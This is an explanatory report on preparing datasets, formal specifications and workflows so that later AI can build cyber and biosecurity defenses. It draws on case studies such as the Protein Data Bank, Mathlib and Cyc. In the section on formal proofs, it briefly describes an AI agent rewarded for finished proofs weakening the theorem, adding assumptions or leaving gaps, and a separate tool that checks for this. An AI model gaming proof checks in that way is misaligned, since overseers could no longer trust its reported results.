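# Preparing data, specifications and workflows now so that stronger AI can build defenses later

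## What is groundwork, and why prepare it before building the defense?

Defending a society against cyberattacks, pandemics and similar dangers takes a lot of skilled work. Programmers find and repair flaws in software, laboratories watch for new pathogens, and officials plan for emergencies. AI systems already do some of this work, and many researchers expect later systems to do far more of it, faster and more cheaply than people can. A programmer who spends a year repairing one program by hand may find that the next year's AI makes the same repair in an afternoon. Some researchers therefore conclude that, until stronger AI arrives, people should work on what it will need and cannot quickly make for itself.

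Groundwork here means data, specifications, tests, workflows and institutional arrangements that people make now so that later AI can build or run defenses faster or better. It does not stop attacks on its own, unlike a finished defense, such as a patched software library or a stockpile of masks, which works as soon as someone deploys it. AI labor is work AI systems do that people would otherwise have to do.

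Groundwork can take the form of data. If a city builds an archive of genetic sequences from its sewage each week before any outbreak, a later AI system can compare a new sample with the archive and pick out what has changed. For software, people can write a formal specification, which states what a program must do in mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check a proof against. A specification for a file-compression program might state that unpacking a packed file always returns the original. People can also write tests, which usually come with a test harness, the code and environment that run a program on chosen inputs and record whether it behaved correctly. An AI system that proposes a repair can then check within minutes whether the repair broke something else. A security team can prepare a workflow by writing down how it handles a reported flaw as a series of steps with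 fixed inputs and outputs, so that AI can take over one step at a time. A group of hospitals can make an institutional arrangement by signing, before any emergency, the agreement under which an AI system may read its patient records.

The window is the period between AI becoming able to build a defense and the arrival of the danger that defense is meant to stop. Suppose that in January AI systems become able to find and repair the flaws in power-grid software, and in July attackers get equally capable systems. Defenders then have a six-month window to finish the repairs. Nobody knows beforehand how long a given window will be, and there may be no window at all. If the danger comes first, only what people have already built will help.

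### How much a few months can change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charts the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long human testers need for them. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November that growth continues on tasks where a computer can check the result. At that pace, models handle tasks almost three times as long after six months and eight times as long after a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company that its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

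The growth rate of the task lengths AI can complete is better established than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI completes much shorter tasks there than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, people have longer to prepare, and each month of delay does less harm.

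### Forethought's case for speeding up particular tools

The main proposal for groundwork comes from the research organization Forethought. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) identify uses of AI that would help humanity through existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. These include AI forecasting, tools for negotiating agreements and checking compliance, better information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. They argue that people can get such tools built sooner.

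General progress in AI roughly determines when a tool becomes possible, and companies will build most of the profitable ones soon afterwards. But markets have gaps and take time to fill them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that outside effort might make a tool with obvious commercial value available only weeks or a few months sooner, but might bring forward a tool that few companies have reason to build by many months or even years. They find a gain of decades hard to imagine. They give no measurements to support these guesses.

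The first suggestion is to invest in data. Developers train a model for a task on examples of it, and for many tasks nobody has gathered good examples. Someone who wants AI to keep leaders from making large mistakes could start collecting identified errors now. Someone who wants to automate research in a field could save researchers' working notes and conversations and share them for later training.

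Task evaluation, which means finding a reliable way to grade how well a system does a job, is closely tied to this. Automatic grading speeds up development by letting a system learn quickly without a human judging each attempt. AlphaGo, for example, could improve by playing Go against itself because the rules determine who won. A public benchmark also speeds up development by giving developers a score to beat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt caution in a footnote that training a system toward one metric may also improve it at other tasks, so the best metric for this purpose is one with little spillover. A defender would gain no advantage over an attacker if training on a defensive task made the model equally better at the attack.

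Other barriers have little to do with AI. A tool can be technically ready and still go unused because its interface is poor, nobody trusts it, the institution that needs it has not prepared to adopt it, or privacy-conscious users lack the privacy technology that would make it acceptable. People can work on all of these problems before the tool exists, which shortens the usual delay between the arrival of the underlying ability and the tool's adoption.

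The proposal has two other parts that fit the definition of groundwork less neatly. One is scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it with a specific task. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the next generation of models may make any particular scaffolding obsolete, but they think it is still worth building if it improves performance during a critical period or helps produce useful data faster. The other is influence over computing power. Once AI does much of the research, progress on a defense will depend increasingly on how much computing power it receives, so early support from company leaders and governments could matter a lot.

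They do not rank these measures, because the right one depends on the bottleneck, how soon the tool must be ready and what a given group can influence. Where data is the bottleneck, for example, a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting the data directly. They advise organizations that already work on one of these dangers to look for tasks that recur often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of automation. These organizations should also rewrite their procedures around standard templates and clear documentation, and keep examples of good work from which an AI system could learn. They think perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on this kind of work.

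The proposal's urgency comes from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument that a small speed-up could put a protective ability ahead of the dangerous ability it counters. To take an invented example, suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus will arrive in month 20, and AI that can catch the virus by screening orders for synthetic DNA will arrive in month 22. Speeding up the screening AI by three months would make it arrive first, in month 19. If it were due in month 40, the same speed-up would only shorten the world's exposure from 20 months to 17.

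A small speed-up changes whether the screening arrives before the danger only when the two dates are close together, and usually nobody knows whether they are. Suppose someone thinks the screening is equally likely to arrive in any month from two years before the danger to two years after it. By that estimate, a three-month gain has a 3-in-48 chance, or about 6%, of reversing the order. That can justify a large effort when millions of lives are at stake, but it is much less than the idea of a reversed order might suggest. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim only that small boosts could have this effect.

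Being first is also not quite enough, because an ability must arrive early enough for people to build the systems that rely on it, as they point out in another footnote. In the invented case, screening becomes possible in month 19 but takes four months to install at the DNA suppliers, so it starts working in month 23, three months after the danger arrives. If the suppliers had prepared their ordering systems and contracts in advance, installation might take two weeks. Removing non-AI barriers can thus matter as much as improving the ability itself.

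The proposal is attractive partly because a single group can start without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often requires many parties to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that later AI will soon make some present work obsolete, and say that where waiting is realistic, people should wait and have the work done cheaply. An organization that wants to follow this advice needs a way to tell which work can wait.

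### Doing now what AI will be comparatively worst at

Ajeya Cotra discussed using AI labor for defense in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She was then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since moved to METR. She expects a period when AI has automated most AI research but is not yet uncontrollably powerful. Progress that would otherwise take ten or twenty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She hopes society will use that period to redirect AI labor from making AI stronger to protection: keeping AI systems under control, finding and patching software flaws before attackers do, and preparing for new pathogens.

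Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, summarizes her estimate of this period as "perhaps a year or less". It resembles the window defined above, except that the arrival of uncontrollable AI closes it for every defense at once. Cotra acknowledges that for the plan to work, the period has to exist, people have to notice that they are approaching it, and it has to last at least six months or so without heroic efforts to slow things down. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

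Some evidence from 2026 makes a short window more plausible. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

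If the window may be that short, people should spend the time before it on work that would otherwise use it up. Cotra's rule is to ask what the AI systems of that period will be "most comparatively disadvantaged in", and to do that now. The rule applies even if AI is by then better than people at everything on the list. Suppose AI will write outbreak-detection software 20 times as fast as people do and negotiate data-sharing agreements twice as fast. A month of human work today would then save the AI a day and a half if spent on the software, and two weeks if spent on the negotiations. People should therefore negotiate now, even though the AI will be better at it.

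Cotra mainly recommends work with a long lead time, meaning the calendar time a task takes however much labor people or machines put into it. Her examples include physical infrastructure for biodefense, such as stocks of protective equipment, and social consensus. She thinks a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down and spend computing power on shared problems, for example, would need years of discussion before officials would consider it in a crisis. AI could help draft such a treaty, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, talk and ratify it. Even pure theory has some lead time. If a solution takes four insights, each of which depends on the one before, a hundred AI systems working in parallel must still find them in order.

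Cotra's rule covers two sorts of difficulty, and one is safer to plan around than the other. Some work is hard for AI because AI lacks the skill. Cotra explains much of this by feedback, since developers can train a model on whether its code ran but cannot easily train it on whether a one-year plan involving thousands of people succeeded. Figures from 2026 partly fit that explanation. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The 25% figure is a reason not to apply the general rule too mechanically, because that work is coding, where AI is supposed to be strong.

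Gaps in AI's skills also close. OpenAI's agents improved from 13% to 35% on the longer research tasks in seven months. Cotra observes that AI that is good at AI research could help fill in the missing skills, so a plan that relies on AI staying bad at policy design, for example, might look mistaken within a year or two.

The case for starting early is stronger for work with long lead times. No later system, however capable, can produce last winter's sewage samples if nobody took them. Cotra's rule seems to favor doing such work first and being more hesitant about data sets and benchmarks that a later system could write for itself. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that AI companies already use computing power to generate training data, which gives some support to that hesitation.

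### Complements, substitutes and a 24-month example

Economists call this the distinction between complements and substitutes. A complement makes another input more valuable, as a road makes a truck more valuable. A substitute can replace another input, as a train can replace a truck. People who recommend groundwork assume that it complements AI labor, so that having the data and specifications ready becomes more useful as AI labor increases. But if AI can do the groundwork itself, AI labor is a substitute for the human effort that went into it.

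An invented example shows why it matters when the groundwork is done. A defense needs 24 months of work at human speed. Nine of those months are groundwork, which AI cannot speed up. Strong AI can do the other 15 months of work 20 times as fast as people, in three quarters of a month. It will arrive in nine months at the earliest, and the window after its arrival will last six months.

If people do nothing before strong AI arrives, the groundwork then takes nine months and the rest takes 0.75, so the defense is ready after 9.75 months, which is too late. If they spend the nine months before its arrival on the groundwork, only the fast part remains, and the defense is ready 0.75 months after AI arrives. If they instead put the same nine months of work into the part that AI could have done, six months of that part remain. AI finishes those in 0.3 months, but the groundwork still takes nine,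 for a total of 9.3 months. That early work brings the defense forward by less than two weeks, and the defense still misses the window by more than three months.

If AI also speeds up the groundwork 20 times, all 24 months of work take 1.2 months with nothing done early. With either nine-month head start, 15 months of work remain, and AI does them in 0.75 months.

| What people do in the nine months before strong AI arrives | Months still needed if AI cannot speed up groundwork | Months still needed if AI speeds up groundwork 20 times |
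|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.75 | 1.2 |
| The groundwork | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nine months of the part AI can automate | 9.3 | 0.75 |

In the middle column, only the groundwork plan fits inside the six-month window. In the right-hand column, every plan fits, including doing nothing, and groundwork no longer has an advantage over other early work.

A short formula covers both columns. Let G be the months of groundwork still to do when strong AI arrives, and A the months of automatable work, both at human speed. Let r be the factor by which AI speeds up the groundwork and s the factor for the rest. If the two parts follow one another, the time still needed is

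G/r + A/s.

A month of groundwork done early saves 1/r months later, and a month of the other work saves 1/s months. Groundwork therefore saves s/r times as much, which is 20 times as much in the middle column and the same amount in the right-hand column. Cotra's rule amounts to choosing the work with the smallest speed-up factor.

The formula also shows how groundwork complements AI. Without the groundwork, AI cuts the job from 24 months to 9.75, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. With it in place, AI cuts the remaining 15 months to 0.75, the full 20 times. If AI then doubles in speed, so that s is 40, a team without the groundwork saves eleven days out of almost ten months, while a team with it finishes in half the time. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go.

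Real groundwork will rarely go as smoothly as in the example, because people who prepare data or specifications for a system that does not exist yet will get some of it wrong. The plan in the example would still work if more than half of the early effort were wasted. It needs only 3.75 useful months of groundwork, which would leave 5.25 months still to do. With the 0.75 months for the automated part, the defense would be ready exactly at the end of the window.

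People must also choose a plan before they know which column they are in. If the two columns are equally likely, each of the other two plans has only a 50% chance of meeting the deadline, while the groundwork plan meets it in both cases. This makes groundwork look like insurance, which people may turn out not to need. If AI turns out to speed up the groundwork 20 times, people will have spent nine months to save less than half a month on a defense that would have been ready in time anyway, and they could have used those nine months to work on another defense.

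The case for early groundwork therefore depends on AI being unable to do it quickly. A speed-up much smaller than 20-fold can be enough to undermine that case. In the example, if AI does the groundwork just over 1.7 times as fast as people do, a plan with no early work fits inside the six-month window. With a three-month window, AI would have to be four times as fast.

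## Have earlier datasets and libraries paid off when stronger AI arrived?

As stronger AI arrived, developers came to rely on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the shapes of biological molecules, and on Mathlib, a library of mathematics written so that computers can check it. They made little use of the Cyc knowledge base or the handwritten rules of early translation software, which had taken people years to build, because later systems learned from ordinary text instead.

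### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years, so for more than fifty years researchers have wanted to compute it from the amino acid sequence alone.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) recounts that scientists at the time shared data by mailing punched cards and magnetic tapes, and that a central archive would save them much of that trouble. Some already expected the data to help predict structures.

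Contributing to the Protein Data Bank was voluntary at first, and its head wrote to crystallographers to encourage them. In the 1980s researchers campaigned to make sharing a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and eventually almost every journal in the field required authors to deposit their structures. A major US funding agency added the same requirement in the early 1990s, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014).

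Early checks covered formatting and obvious errors, and later ones covered the geometry and chemistry of each molecule. Until 2008, crystallographers could deposit a structure without the X-ray measurements behind it, so the bank's staff could not always check one against the other. That year, critics alleged that twelve structures in the archive rested on fabricated data. The bank convened experts, who ran new checks on the whole archive and could pick out the suspect structures. Changing the file format took even longer. A committee appointed by the International Union of Crystallography created a better format in the 1990s, and the bank adopted it in 1999 under new managers. Software developers did not agree to use it until 2011, and it became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019.

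AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was trained on this archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training used structures released by 30 April 2018. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at about 132,000. The often-quoted figure of 170,000, which also appears in *Structural biology*, is closer to the size of the whole archive in late 2020, when DeepMind announced its results.

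Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues (2022), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, estimate that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to reproduce, and the entire archive about $20 billion. At that price, AlphaFold 2's training structures represent about $13 billion of laboratory work. Training the model took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialized processor cores.

The archive also made it possible to measure success. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or are about to find but have not made public, so contestants can't look up the answers. The organizers send out only the amino-acid sequences and usually give contestants three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results.

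The main CASP score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone of a protein matches the experimental one. Above 50, a prediction usually has the right overall fold, and above about 90 it is as accurate as many experimental structures. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. In 2020, the best predictions for about two-thirds of all 96 targets scored above 90. AlphaFold 2 produced nearly all of the best predictions that year, and other groups beat it on only four targets.

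The contest also shows that more data doesn't always produce progress by itself. In one CASP category, entrants predicted which pairs of amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Accuracy stayed at around 20% between 2000 and 2014, although the amount of relevant sequence data grew enormously. It then rose to just under 50% in 2016 with better statistical methods and to about 70% in 2018 with deep learning. Much of the information these methods used had been available for years.

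### Could AlphaFold have managed without the archive?

AlphaFold probably would not have succeeded if no experimental structures had existed. Researchers had long tried to simulate the physics of folding instead, which Jumper and colleagues describe as very difficult even for moderately sized proteins. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, by the Protein Data Bank's European partner, states more bluntly that AlphaFold's advance "would not have been possible" without the archive. The partner has an interest in that conclusion, but the failure of the alternatives supports it.

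AlphaFold may not have needed all 132,000 structures. Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 that anyone can train, and retrained it on random samples of the data. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced distances between nearby atoms. The score peaked at 0.83 with the full set and passed 0.81 with only 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the data. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 the first AlphaFold achieved at CASP in 2018, though on different proteins.

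Variety mattered more than the number of chains. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from only 10% of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. The models trained on small samples also failed to learn some uncommon structural features that barely affect the overall score. This suggests that a group preparing data on a limited budget would do better to collect a few examples of many kinds of case before adding more of any one kind.

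The experiment probably understates the archive's importance, though. Ahdritz and colleagues drew their 1,000 chains from a collection that laboratories had spent almost fifty years making diverse, and they trained a design that DeepMind had already refined using all of the data. Researchers with only 1,000 structures might never have produced that design. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that DeepMind's 2018 entry built directly on ideas from other CASP contestants, who had worked with the same archive for years.

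AlphaFold 2 also relied on databases of sequences from proteins whose shapes were unknown. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and its accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 of them. Removing either of two large sequence databases lowered its average CASP score by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. The two databases were largely substitutes, so testing them one at a time would have made both seem unimportant.

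AlphaFold also made some of its own training data. DeepMind had an early version predict about 350,000 structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new version on these together with the experimental structures, which improved accuracy considerably. But the early version had learned from laboratory results, so the AI could extend the archive only after people had built it. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) traces some of the system's successes with proteins that take more than one shape to examples in its training data. This is another sign that measured data still limit what the system can do.

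### Mathlib and AI provers

Mathlib contains mathematical definitions and proofs written by people rather than measurements. Contributors write in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small conventional program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013. At a conference in Cambridge in 2017, its users decided to move most of its mathematics into a separate library, Mathlib. According to *What is the point of computers?* (2021), the library then contained little beyond basic algebra, some topology and the rational numbers, and had no clear goal except to give people a place to experiment.

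Volunteers have written most of mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2019) describes it as a unified library with no central group of authors. *Formalizing Geometric Algebra in Lean* (2021) reported 388,000 lines of code and 159 contributors, and by 2025 the library had well over a million lines. Mathematicians joined because the library helped with their own projects. Each project added definitions and theorems that made the next one easier, and each success attracted more people.

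The library needs constant upkeep. Improving a definition may break proofs that depend on it. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes how contributors adapt old code, keep the time to check the whole library reasonable, and review every addition before accepting it. Automatic checks called linters catch common mistakes. This work keeps the library consistent enough for a newcomer, human or machine, to build on any part of it.

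AI provers, which search for formal proofs, depend on the Mathlib library even for the definitions used to state a problem. Before a prover can work on a claim about prime numbers, someone must state it in Lean, and Mathlib supplies the definition of a prime. Provers can also learn from Mathlib's proofs and cite its theorems as steps in new ones. In 2023, the LeanDojo project turned nearly 100,000 of Mathlib's theorems and proofs into training and test data. Its prover searched the library for theorems likely to help with the next step of a proof.

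Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from human proofs in Mathlib, then practiced on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean, which graded each practice proof automatically. As with AlphaFold, people supplied the initial data, and AI then generated far more practice material. In 2024, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. In 2025, provers from Harmonic and ByteDance also wrote their Olympiad proofs in Lean.

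Mathlib's contribution is harder to measure than the Protein Data Bank's, because retraining a prover on a tenth of the proofs would not show what happens when a tenth of the definitions are missing. Olympiad problems need little advanced mathematics, so solving them is weaker evidence of the value of the library's specialized parts. A prover working on current research needs those parts much more, unless it can write good definitions itself.

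### Two cases where later AI did without the handmade material

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped making new ones, which he blamed on a lack of background knowledge. So he had people write that knowledge down in formal logic. A typical rule might be that people who sit next to each other at work know each other. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc using that inference to flag possible insider trading.

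Lenat saw the handwritten rules as groundwork for a stronger AI. He predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and even run its own scientific experiments, according to a summary of the project's history on the website Neon Vagabond. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. By 1995, according to Lenat's *CYC*, his team had spent a hundred person-years and written about a million rules. Liu's *Cyc* puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that the project never reached the maturity Lenat had promised.

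Large language models, by contrast, learn much of the same everyday knowledge by reading ordinary text, and their developers did not need Cyc's rules to train them. Liu also blames the company's secrecy, since outsiders had little chance to test or improve Cyc. Others are more sympathetic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make this approach to AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. Cyc found paying customers, but it did not become the foundation for later AI.

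Translation software went through a similar change. Early commercial systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote for each language. The total cost of this work is hard to estimate because many companies did it separately over decades. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, says that such systems "require a lot of work by linguists". Och's team at Google instead gave a computer billions of words of text, including existing human translations, and had it learn which phrases in one language tended to match which phrases in another.

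By October 2007, Google had replaced the rule-based software it licensed from Systran with its own statistical models, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). The switch covered all 25 languages that Google then offered, Search Engine Land's *Google Translate Drops Systran For Home Brewed Translation* reports. About nine years later, Google began replacing the statistical models with neural networks. These translated whole sentences at a time instead of piece by piece, according to Google's *Found in translation*.

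Human translations remained useful through both changes of method. *3rd July 2007* (Willison, 2007) mentions United Nations documents among the texts that Google's statistical system analyzed. Translators had produced these for diplomats to read, and nobody had to redo the work when neural networks arrived, because those also learn from texts paired with their translations. The linguists' rules took skilled human effort too, but they recorded one theory of how to translate, whereas the documents were examples of the finished task.

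### Why some of the material lasted

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) uses translation to illustrate how AI progress can make earlier work irrelevant, and suggests that well-curated datasets are safer than improvements tied to one model. The four cases mostly support this, but "data" is too broad a category to be a useful guide, since it also includes Cyc's rules. The table compares the cases on more specific features and adds the translated documents as a fifth row.

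| Material | What people recorded | Open to outsiders | Test of success | Technique it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Molecular shapes found by experiment | Yes | Comparison with a new experimental structure | No particular one |
| Mathlib | Definitions and proofs | Yes | Automatic proof checking | Lean, but no particular AI method |
| Cyc | General rules about everyday life | Mostly no | No agreed public test | Logical reasoning from handwritten rules |
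| Translation rules | Grammar rules and dictionaries | Mostly no | Public translation contests | Rule-based translation |
| Translated documents | Finished translations | Often | Public translation contests | No particular one |

Human interpretation seems safe enough to build on when it can be checked independently, as Lean checks the proofs in Mathlib. A simple preference for raw measurement would wrongly exclude Mathlib and the translated documents. Even a structure deposited in the Protein Data Bank is an interpretation, a model that a crystallographer fits to X-ray measurements. The bank became more reliable once outsiders could compare the models with the measurements. In 2002 it removed purely theoretical models, which had no such measurements behind them, from its main archive.

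A clear test of success helped developers in several of these cases, but it did not protect the material they had prepared. Och (2005) describes Google's entry in a yearly translation contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such contests made it easier for developers to show how well new methods performed against handwritten rules. Cyc had no equivalent test, which may help explain how the project could continue for decades without a clear verdict. A good test is therefore useful even when groundwork is failing, because it gives developers an early reason to stop.

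All of the successes and none of the failures were open access, but with so few cases this could easily be a coincidence. Publishing Cyc's rules in 1995 would have let more people try them, but it would hardly have stopped language models from learning the same things from text. Openness probably mattered more for the Protein Data Bank, because DeepMind could train on it without negotiating with thousands of laboratories.

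Dependence on one technique best explains why some of these projects failed. Cyc's rules were useful mainly to a system that reasoned by formal logic, and Systran's mainly to a system that translated by rule. Protein structures, by contrast, were useful to crystallographers, drug designers and several generations of prediction software before AlphaFold existed. Mathlib is a partial exception. It would lose much of its value if mathematicians abandoned Lean, but any AI that can write Lean can use it, whatever the AI's design.

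### What four famous cases leave out

The even split between success and failure in these four cases comes only from how they were chosen, so nobody can calculate from them how often groundwork pays off. People remember the Protein Data Bank because AlphaFold made it famous and Cyc because it failed on a grand scale, but most datasets had neither outcome.

A fairer test would start with a list of datasets from some past year and follow all of them. Crystallography gives a small example of what that might show. Berman, Vallat and Lawson describe two archives older than the Protein Data Bank, founded in 1941 and 1965, which hold X-ray diffraction patterns and small-molecule structures respectively. Each has more than a million entries, several times as many as the Protein Data Bank, and a similar tradition of careful standards. Both are useful to scientists, but neither is known for an AI advance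 on the scale of AlphaFold. In 1971 the Protein Data Bank had only seven entries, so there would have been little reason to pick it over the other two.

Timing is a further problem, because none of the four projects had to be ready before a particular AI system arrived. The Protein Data Bank was 49 years old when AlphaFold 2 succeeded, and it had no formal guidelines on depositing data for its first 18 years. Its supporters could wait that long because the archive was useful all along, with 900 million downloads in 2019 alone. Laboratories had paid to determine the structures for their own research, so AlphaFold's training data was almost free. Lenat's backers spent about a hundredth of what the archive would cost to replace, but much of what they funded would be useful only if his plan for AI worked.

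A group preparing a defense may have only a few years and no comparable group of existing users. The OpenFold experiment is somewhat encouraging because 1,000 structures at $100,000 each would cost about $100 million, half of what Cyc cost. Laboratories could work on many structures at once, so the job would not take 49 years. But the group would have to pay for the structures itself and choose 1,000 sufficiently varied proteins before anyone had built the system that would learn from them.

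## What can a stronger AI do with a formal specification?

Given a formal specification, an AI system can search for a proof that a program meets it on every input, and can often write the program too. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. People still have to check that the specification describes what they want, and in several recent projects that has become most of the human work.

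### From specification to checked proof

A first attempt at specifying a program that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. An AI system looking for the easiest program to prove correct could well choose that one. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as it occurs in the input.

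| What the program does | Output for 3, 1, 3 | In order? | Exactly the input's items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | (empty) | Yes | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| Sorts but drops repeated items | 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| Sorts | 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

The two requirements together leave only one correct output for any input. They still allow a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order. Such a program would never finish in practice on a list of thirty numbers, so if speed matters, the specification has to cover it too.

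The next step is to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. One simple sorting program takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already handled. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step. Here the invariant is that the handled items are in order and are exactly the items taken so far. This is true at the start, when no items have been handled, and if it is true before an insertion, it is true afterwards. Once the program has inserted the last item, the invariant means that the whole list is in order and contains exactly the original items, as the specification requires. Unlike a test, which checks a single list, the proof covers every list of any length.

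Finding a good invariant can be hard, but checking one is routine. If an AI system proposes the weaker invariant that the handled items are in order, the requirement about the items does not follow, so the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, points out that wrong guesses can waste time and computing power but cannot get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker works correctly (Donaldson, 2026). An AI can therefore still be useful for this work even if 99 out of 100 of its guesses are wrong.

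But the AI must not be able to change what it is asked to prove. An agent rewarded for finished proofs might weaken the theorem, add a convenient assumption, or leave a gap. Lean, the proof language behind Mathlib, allows such gaps by providing a placeholder for unproved steps. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to write proofs about cryptographic software, has a separate tool check that the agent hasn't changed the theorem.

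A proof is usually about a mathematical model of the program, so people also have to trust the tool that translated the code into that model. They trust the proof checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them as well. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between program and specification from the gap between specification and world. A proof closes only the first gap, so in the sorting example, a flawless proof about the empty-list program would have been worthless.

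### What proofs used to cost

Few companies verified their software this way because the proof can be much longer than the code, as two projects show. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Donaldson reports that it has 8,700 lines of C code and around 165,000 lines of proof that the code behaves as specified, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of C. CompCert, a compiler for C, has 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, about 4,000 define the meaning of the programming languages involved, and the other 32,000 are proof.

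*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the work at about 27 person-years for seL4 and six for CompCert, though its line counts differ from Donaldson's. When the seL4 team added one feature after the first proof, they needed about another person-year to verify the kernel again. Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification twice as long would need a proof four times as long.

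These figures are encouraging for anyone preparing specifications for later AI. In CompCert, the definitions that serve as its specification take up less than a tenth of the lines. If AI can supply the proofs, people could write a relatively short specification and leave a much larger amount of work to AI. Line counts somewhat understate the effort that specification takes, because a line that people must argue about and agree on takes longer than a line of routine proof.

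### What changed with the models of late 2025

Donaldson worked on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, then moved mainly to randomized testing, partly because proofs did not scale to real software. He describes the best models of late 2025 (he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) as a step change in formal proof. With AI's help, he completed a sizeable proof about random data generation and the theory of Turing machines in Lean, a language he had never used. He has a stake in the claim because he has since taken on a funded project that depends on AI being good at formal proof, but he also struggled with the older methods for twelve years and so has a good basis for comparison.

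Models were already useful for some of this work before then. Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write verified programs from 12,504 formal specifications. According to ARIA, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, 44% in a similar system for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses automatic solvers for much of the reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

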